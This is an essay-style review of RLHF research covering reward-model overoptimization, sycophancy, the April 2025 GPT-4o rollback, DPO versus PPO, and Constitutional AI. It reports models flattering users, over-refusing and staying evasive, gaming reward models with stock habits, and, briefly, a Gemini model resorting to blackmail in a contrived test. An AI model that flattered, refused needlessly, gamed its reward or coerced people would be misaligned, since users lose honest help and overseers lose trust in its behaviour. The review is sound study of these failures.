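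Small differences between such scores deserve caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the test varies both the timing and strength of the user's objection, so it is hard to tell what changed the model's answer. It also cites work showing that models score quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

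Overoptimization can happen even if labelers don't prefer flattery. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI a month before ChatGPT's release. Measuring it with people would have taken too many comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to copy its choices. They then optimized policies against the copies and had the gold model score the results.

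For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constant $a$ reflects how quickly answers improve at first, and $b$ how quickly the copy's errors take over. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ as an illustration. True reward peaks at $d = 2.72$, where it is 1.36, and falls back to zero at $d = 7.39$. Past that point the policy is worse than before training, even though the copy's score may still be rising.

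Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises it to 1.79. A better reward model therefore allows more useful training but doesn't prevent the eventual decline. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the standard safeguard, worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't yield a higher gold score at any given distance from it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

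Giving up reinforcement learning doesn't prevent overoptimization. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that best-of-N sampling follows a similar curve, $R(d) = d(a - bd)$, where $R$ is the score from a reward model standing in for human judgment and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The paper fitted this curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then used it to predict the results for 60,000. DPO can also overoptimize.

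The gold model was trained on judgments from OpenAI's labelers, so if they liked flattery, it would have given flattering answers higher scores. The curve therefore shows the damage from copying the gold model inaccurately, but not the damage from any bias it learned from the labelers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and described the training and testing in detail.

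OpenAI trains these updates on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

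OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each reward signal, but a small shift can be enough to favor flattery. For example, a flattering answer might score 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer would then score 0.4 points lower overall if the primary reward had 80% of the weight and user ratings had the rest, but 0.2 points higher if the primary reward had 60%.

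Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they are more likely than independent raters to hold any mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, while paid labelers often rate answers to someone else's.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in the A/B test, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI considered these impressions but launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this as the wrong call.

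On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

Most of these changes concerned evaluation. OpenAI said it would revise how it collected and used user feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on that feedback. Users' approval would therefore remain part of the aim. The promise to block a model even if users like it is evidence that preference tests weren't entrenched. The rollback is weaker evidence, because OpenAI acted only after release and probably partly in response to users' complaints.

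### Repairs to the reward model

Researchers have spent years making reward models harder to exploit. One common method is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that a trick that works on one will fail on the others. If each model's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging four models cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, and averaging 16 cuts it to 0.25. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as scoring flattering answers one point too high.

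*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human-labeled data and found that they reduced reward hacking but left several real hacks in place. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the same pattern. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the best possible one, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that best satisfies that bias. This is a practical worry for users of open reward models, many of which share a base model or training data. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews variants that need less compute, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models or giving one model several scoring heads.

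Developers can also subtract points for a known fault, as a length penalty does for extra words. If a reward model gives an undeserved 0.5 points for every 100 words of padding, a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words cancels the bonus. But the penalty also discourages useful detail, as length corrections on leaderboards do, and training may then push the policy toward some other feature that the reward model overrates.

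Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect agreement with the user, and subtracted its output from the reward. This penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Freedman was a doctoral student, presented the method in a 2024 notice, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, as a general way to reduce behavior that RLHF doesn't discourage enough. Shapira and colleagues later proved that an agreement penalty of the right size prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the earlier example, with a gap of 1 point, a penalty of 1 would return agreement to its original 20%. They didn't test their penalty in training, and it requires a reliable detector. Soft endorsement can look like neutrality, and a policy may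 learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues added penalties as new faults appeared. They trained one policy to reply to counseling patients and another to write stories. Every five training steps, a separate language model read a sample of answers and looked for bad habits that seemed to earn high scores. It could add one penalty at a time, and each penalty that applied subtracted 0.5 points from an answer's score.

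| Average benchmark score, late in training | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the counseling score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, while the reward kept rising. About 60% of the replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

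Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counseling reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the habits they had found, increasing its training data by half. The policy still exploited the new reward model, mostly through different habits. The new model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the old one, so the usual test of a reward model would not have revealed either failure.

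These researchers knew about the alternatives. They describe automatic checks as the standard reward for mathematics and code, where training can continue much longer without this kind of decline. They kept a preference model because no program can verify good counseling, and because written criteria reward only what their writers thought to include. They defend this choice on its merits, for tasks where developers have the fewest other options, so it is weak evidence that past investment keeps developers using reward models.

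### Flaws that don't depend on human raters

An AI judge's instructions can lead it to reward agreement, even without human raters. In another experiment from "From Preference Data to Personalization", Claude Opus wrote grading guides for 20 agreeable-sounding values, and a language model used them to reward a small Llama model. The guide for supportiveness favored replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it.

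Overoptimization can also occur without human evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used AI evaluators to train a model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores continued to climb. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse in accuracy. Models can exploit written rubrics too.

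Any judge that knows less than the model it is judging can be persuaded by a wrong answer. A person who can't find the error in an argument will reward the version that sounds best, and a weak AI judge can make the same mistake. A program that compares an answer with a known solution avoids this problem, but it works only where such a solution exists.

Reward hacking is a reason to drop RLHF only if another reward is harder to exploit on the same task. Sycophancy is a more direct argument against human ratings, especially users' ratings of answers to their own prompts, but developers can reduce it by choosing different raters or asking them different questions.

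### Does RLHF hide deeper problems?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided the method's problems into tractable ones, which better RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require some other method. They classed sycophancy that comes from raters' biases as tractable, and commented that it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

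Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of judging hard tasks among RLHF's fundamental problems. In one experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Another problem is that people can be misled, so rewarding their approval also rewards successful deception. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should either avoid these problems by not using RLHF or compensate for them with other safety measures. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that patches will keep running into a computational limit, but their proof concerns representing the values of a whole population robustly and doesn't show that sycophancy is unavoidable.

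Some safety researchers also worried that RLHF could make matters worse by appearing to work. It trains a model to stop doing things that look bad, so bad behavior that looks fine can survive. With the obvious problems gone, developers might feel safe and put off a deeper fix.

Christiano answered this charge in his 2023 defense of RLHF. He argued that researchers who want to see the symptoms can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to study, including those in which a model misleads its overseer. He also doubted that withholding RLHF would force developers to find a deeper fix, since they would try many other superficial remedies first and probably adopt RLHF later anyway. But he didn't regard every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, and he had always expected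 simple versions of it to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate.

Later research supports Christiano's point about studying failures. Sharma and colleagues could trace sycophancy through the labels, the reward model and the policy because Anthropic had built all three. Whether RLHF delayed deeper fixes is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what developers would have done without it. The best evidence would be a promising remedy that a company set aside because its models already pleased people. In a small, similar case, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users before the April update to GPT-4o, but it hadn't made their work part of its launch checks.

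## Direct preference optimization and what it removed

Ensembles and penalties make a reward model harder to exploit. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford proposed removing the separate reward model. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that developers can train the policy on preference data with nearly the same loss that trains a reward model. DPO soon became the main alternative to PPO, so it is a good test of whether the training algorithm was entrenched.

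### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

DPO starts from the policy that exactly maximizes the RLHF objective, which Shapira and colleagues also used to analyze sycophancy. Written out in full, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-piece answers.

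Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not the answer, so it is the same for both answers and cancels.

The earlier sycophancy example shows the cancellation. Agreement scored 1 point more than correction, and training with $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of agreement from 20% to about 40%, while correction fell from 80% to about 60%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.7 for agreement and −0.3 for correction. They differ by 1, so the reward gap can be calculated from the probabilities alone.

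The last step puts the model in training, $\pi$, in place of the ideal policy and adjusts it to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

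Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. This gives a 57% predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and a loss of about 0.55. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

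Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, 43% in this example, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and answering in dialogue.

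### What DPO kept

DPO replaces one of the five layers, the training algorithm. Developers no longer have to fit a separate reward model or have the policy generate answers during training. They still need a judge to compare answers, and the policy still learns to produce what that judge prefers. DPO also doesn't require a new kind of evaluation.

DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score per answer explains which answers people prefer. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the trained policy as a byproduct of fitting a reward model to the preference data. Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, but *Suan* notes that most optimize one general objective. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes RLHF-style methods as a group for still condensing comparisons into one score and shifting the reference model toward answers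 that score well.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing the reward model prevents overoptimization. They studied DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same log ratios in different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data from OpenAI's 2020 study, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

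As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies trained with a $\beta$ small enough to let them move far often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic fitted about equally well.

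DPO's overoptimization is partly due to its loss function. If every pair in the data has a clear winner, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 95% requires a gap of about 29 between the log ratios, so the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must grow by a factor of about six trillion. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead, and it was less prone to overoptimization, especially in the largest model.

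DPO's loss also doesn't score answers that are missing from the data. If there are three possible answers and two judges disagree about the first two, a policy that writes each of those half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always writes the third, which nobody has judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved that every policy PPO can find from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, while DPO admits further solutions that PPO rules out. PPO can penalize drift toward unjudged text because it applies the KL penalty to answers the policy writes during training, whereas DPO uses only the stored pairs.

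Xu and colleagues saw the practical effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on safety comparisons. After DPO, the model gave safe answers 55% of the time. Training it to imitate the dataset's safe answers before DPO brought it closer to the data and raised the rate to 72%. Four rounds of DPO on new answers labeled by a reward model raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% and gave more helpful answers.

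Later work describes the same weakness. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO models wrote overlong answers full of meaningless repetition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider direct methods more susceptible to overoptimization than standard RLHF. Their paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, reweights the loss to account for what the reference model would write. Researchers have thus proposed a series of fixes for DPO, much as they did for reward models.

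### DPO against PPO

In early 2024, ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues traced part of this discrepancy to badly tuned PPO. They tested a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on introductory programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of five programs worked. The imitation-trained model solved 38.6%. PPO with basic settings cut that to 18.0%, but larger batches, normalized rewards and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. In academic tests, PPO, the established method, suffered from the same lack of effort that Fishman and Hancox-Li worried about for neglected methods.

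With the better settings, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers higher than DPO's in 42% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO's higher in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% and the imitation-trained model solved 15.2%, but DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets. Repeating DPO on new programs raised its score to only 3.2%. These coding results don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO used the test results directly as a reward, while DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

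In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with each algorithm on the same five preference datasets and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With equal numbers of preference pairs, switching from DPO to PPO raised the average score by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback while keeping DPO raised it by 3.2. Training on Arena votes from 2024 made the model worse than it had been before preference training, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Staying with a familiar dataset could therefore hurt a developer's model more than staying with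 a familiar algorithm.

Newer experiments suggest that much of PPO's advantage came from training on answers the model wrote as it learned. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at Meta. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training, while in online DPO, the model being trained wrote new ones at every step. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to ordinary requests, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems.

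| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO with new answers from an updated model every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in mathematics and better on AlpacaEval. A machine judge scores AlpacaEval by preference, so that lead may partly reflect the judge's preferences, but the mathematics results are harder to explain that way. Updating the answer-generating model only once every 10 steps still achieved most of the gain. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar gap in protein structure prediction, where online DPO kept improving with more feedback and offline DPO stayed flat.

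Achieving these gains requires much of what DPO had removed. The policy has to write answers during training again, and a reward model or a checking program has to score them. Only DPO's loss function remains, and it may be the least important part. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the variants scored significantly higher than the original on school mathematics problems. In preliminary tests on writing personalized product reviews, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from four of these variants.

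Li also compared DPO with a version of GRPO at the same size. GRPO solved 58.0% of the school problems, imitation 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. On harder mathematics, the five methods Li tested were within 0.54 points of one another. Rankings also changed with size. SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, was the worst of the direct methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for imitation. Li didn't run GRPO at 7 billion, so the study doesn't show whether it would still lead at that size.

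Two findings from 2024 have held up: direct methods overoptimize, and training on a fixed set of old answers lowers performance. The stronger claim, that DPO is inherently worse than PPO, looks doubtful now that online DPO matches GRPO in mathematics. But repeated DPO failed on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments even though the feedback was almost perfect, which is still a reason for caution. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the ranking of methods, which reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, could reverse again at larger sizes.

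### When users want different things

Both RLHF and DPO fit a single set of scores to choices made by many people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much worse off this can leave users on average. In their model, each answer $y$ gives each user a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1. A user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$, where a larger $k$ means that choices follow utilities more closely. (The paper calls this number $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty weight.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the best achievable average utility.

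Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons record strong preferences poorly. Suppose $k = 5$, and 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 81% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The minority chooses A 99% of the time, and the majority chooses B 62% of the time. B wins 51% of all comparisons, although its average utility is only 0.08 and A's is 0.19. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

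Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $k/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which has no reward model that scores single answers, achieves this bound. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, even without a KL limit. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. DPO gives the same policy as RLHF in this model, so it has the same distortion.

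The exponential case needs three answers. Suppose $k = 10$ and all but one in 5,000 users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. The remaining users get 1 from B and 0 from the others. Almost everyone chooses C over A or B, but the minority makes B beat C slightly more often than A does. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model also hardly ever writes C, the KL limit prevents training from picking C, so it picks B. B's average utility is 0.0002, while A's is 0.1, 500 times as much. Nash learning would pick A, which users choose over B 73% of the time.

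This failure requires very unusual data. With these numbers, C has to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as A or B, even though the reference model hardly ever writes it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that Haghtalab also co-wrote, focuses on that mismatch. In it, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyzed RLHF with reward clipping, which confines the reward model's scores to a fixed range. They found that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly as $k \times B$, where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparison data and how often the reference model writes it. A hundredfold mismatch gives a $B$ of only 4.6. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just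 because users disagree.

The Bradley–Terry assumption therefore does limited harm when a laboratory collects comparisons on its own model's answers. Reusing public data is riskier because other models wrote those answers. The reply's guarantee covers RLHF with clipped rewards and doesn't automatically extend to DPO, which has no separate reward scores to clip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the reward model without offering any theory of whose preferences should count. Arena's rankings also rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and Gölz and colleagues warn that its top chatbot could be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

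Nash learning drops the single score but still learns from comparisons, which don't record how strong a preference is. Capturing that would take a different signal, such as ratings of how much each answer helped. Better aggregation can reduce the information lost to disagreement among raters, but not the information lost by relying on comparisons.

### Why DPO spread so quickly

DPO was easier to adopt than PPO because, as Ivison and colleagues note, it takes less computing, time and engineering. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as giving up robustness for simplicity. For a university group with a few chips, the alternative to DPO was often a badly tuned PPO.

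Existing data made the switch to DPO easier still. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the original paper that developers would like to "reuse preference datasets publicly available" instead of collecting new ones. A rival method that needed a different kind of data would not have had this advantage.

In early 2024, academics used DPO, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Entrenchment could explain why these laboratories stayed with PPO, but they also had the resources to tune it properly, and the controlled tests of that year favored it. Meta had built a PPO system for Llama 2 and moved to DPO for Llama 3 a year later, so its existing system didn't prevent the switch.

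Some DPO training used new preference pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained research agents on about 21,000 of them. An AI judge scored several attempts at each task for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality, and the researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst. They chose DPO to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning, which suggests that low cost was DPO's main attraction. But because DPO required pairs, they reduced the judge's detailed scores to wins and losses.

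That habit seems to do little harm. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DPO used only the best and worst answers and did as well as or better than GRPO, which used the full scores. Developers can also avoid pairs by using KTO, a direct method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. In Li's tests, KTO scored 2.1 points higher than DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points lower on one with 7 billion. If pairs persist mainly because the first datasets used them, their persistence is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, which is harmless, at least for the tasks tested.

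## Replacing human judges with AI feedback and written principles

DPO changed the algorithm but kept the human judges. Five months earlier, in December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had kept reinforcement learning against a reward model but replaced some of the human judges with a language model that followed a list of written principles, called a constitution.

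A fault in their own RLHF assistant partly motivated the researchers. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because crowd-workers had rewarded evasion. Correcting this with human feedback would have meant buying new labels under new instructions. With written principles, the researchers could edit the text and have a model produce the labels again, which makes such corrections cheaper.

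### Criticism and revision

The method starts from an assistant that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF to be helpful, with no training against harm. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They then asked the assistant to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer without it. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The rewritten answer advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy.

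The researchers wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, each stressing a different aspect of harm. They revised every answer four times, drawing a pair at random for each revision. They then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers from the RLHF assistant. The training data included neither the principles nor the criticism.

Criticizing an answer before revising it helped small models write less harmful revisions but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms but still improved its answers. Bai and colleagues kept the step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning more visible.

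### Comparisons made by a model

In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model reads the conversation and one of 16 principles for choosing between answers, then picks one in a multiple-choice format. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The judge's probabilities for A and B become the label, so a label can express doubt. If the judge gives A a probability of $p$ and the reward model predicts $P$, the loss is

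$$-p \log P - (1-p)\log(1-P)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability $P$ equals the label $p$, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39, and a label of 99% to a gap of 4.6. When the researchers let the judge reason step by step before choosing, it was almost certain every time, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore restricted these labels to between 40% and 60%, so the target gap for any one comparison was at most 0.41.

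Once the comparisons were labeled, training proceeded as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues combined the 182,831 AI comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning with the settings from their earlier work. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The assistant that wrote the first revisions was also an RLHF model, as was the judge in the version with step-by-step reasoning, so human preferences shaped both.

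The researchers could also have used AI labels for helpfulness, but they only set out to show that a model could replace people in judging harm. Keeping the rest of the pipeline made this easy to try. Anthropic's existing investment in RLHF helped it adopt a partial substitute for it, much as public preference data later helped others adopt DPO.

### AI labels against human labels

Crowd-workers compared the resulting assistants in conversation and rated the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were also hardly ever evasive. Replacing the human judge did not prevent overoptimization, however, and with too much training these models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers.

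This comparison favored the new method in two ways. The constitutional models began reinforcement learning from the model trained on revised answers, while the RLHF models began from a plain pretrained one. The researchers also told the crowd-workers judging the models to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, but the human labels used to train the RLHF models were collected when the instructions probably encouraged evasion. Some of the difference may therefore come from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to the human labelers.

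A Google team led by Harrison Lee ran a cleaner test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the same small model with the same algorithm, once on human labels and once on labels from a larger model, and asked people to judge the results.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the imitation-trained model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the imitation-trained model | 64% | 63% |
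| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose each half the time. For summaries and everyday chat, AI labels were about as good as the human labels available and cost much less. AI feedback's lead on harmlessness is less certain, because the human labels for dialogue came from HH-RLHF, whose quality NVIDIA's researchers later criticized. Labels from well-supervised experts might have closed the gap.

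AI judges have biases of their own. When Lee's team swapped the order of two summaries, the largest judge still chose the summary in the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. The team averaged the results from both orders to cancel this position bias. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to cancel, and Arena later measured a strong preference of this kind. A judge can also pick up the tastes of its makers' labelers, since companies usually build judges from assistants that have already had preference training.

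Models can pass on habits through example answers as well as through judgements. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through imitation training but no reinforcement learning. It was often confused about the date, and in a highly contrived test it resorted to blackmail. Both habits came largely from the model that had written its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habits, but deleting the prompts did not. Constitutional AI's first phase also relies on model-written answers, so a new model could acquire traits that are not in the written principles and that filtering does not remove.

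### Different uses for a written document

One clear advantage of written principles over preference comparisons is that people can read them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) quotes researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, who consider a preference dataset a way of programming a model with instructions that nobody can simply "inspect" or debug. But a published document only states how a company wants its model to behave, and how closely the model follows it depends on the training.

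A company can publish detailed principles and still train its models with ordinary RLHF. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, partly as guidance for the people who rate answers for RLHF. The same text could instead be used to instruct an AI judge or to train a model directly.

In Anthropic's character training, which it described in June 2024, Claude judged its own replies against written principles. Researchers wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote messages that users might send, produced several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a reward model on these rankings. People no longer made the comparisons, though researchers still chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behavior. As in 2022, the training signal took the form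 of comparisons between replies, and a reward model learned from them.

Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies. The researchers put a relevant policy into the prompt of a reasoning model, so that it works through the policy before it answers. A judge model, also given the policy, discards poor attempts. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate both the reasoning and the answer, which it can do only by learning what the policy contains. Reinforcement learning follows, and the judge again uses the policy to score answers. In constitutional AI, only the critic and the judge are given the principles, whereas a model trained by deliberative alignment can recall its policies and apply them to a request that none of its training examples covered.

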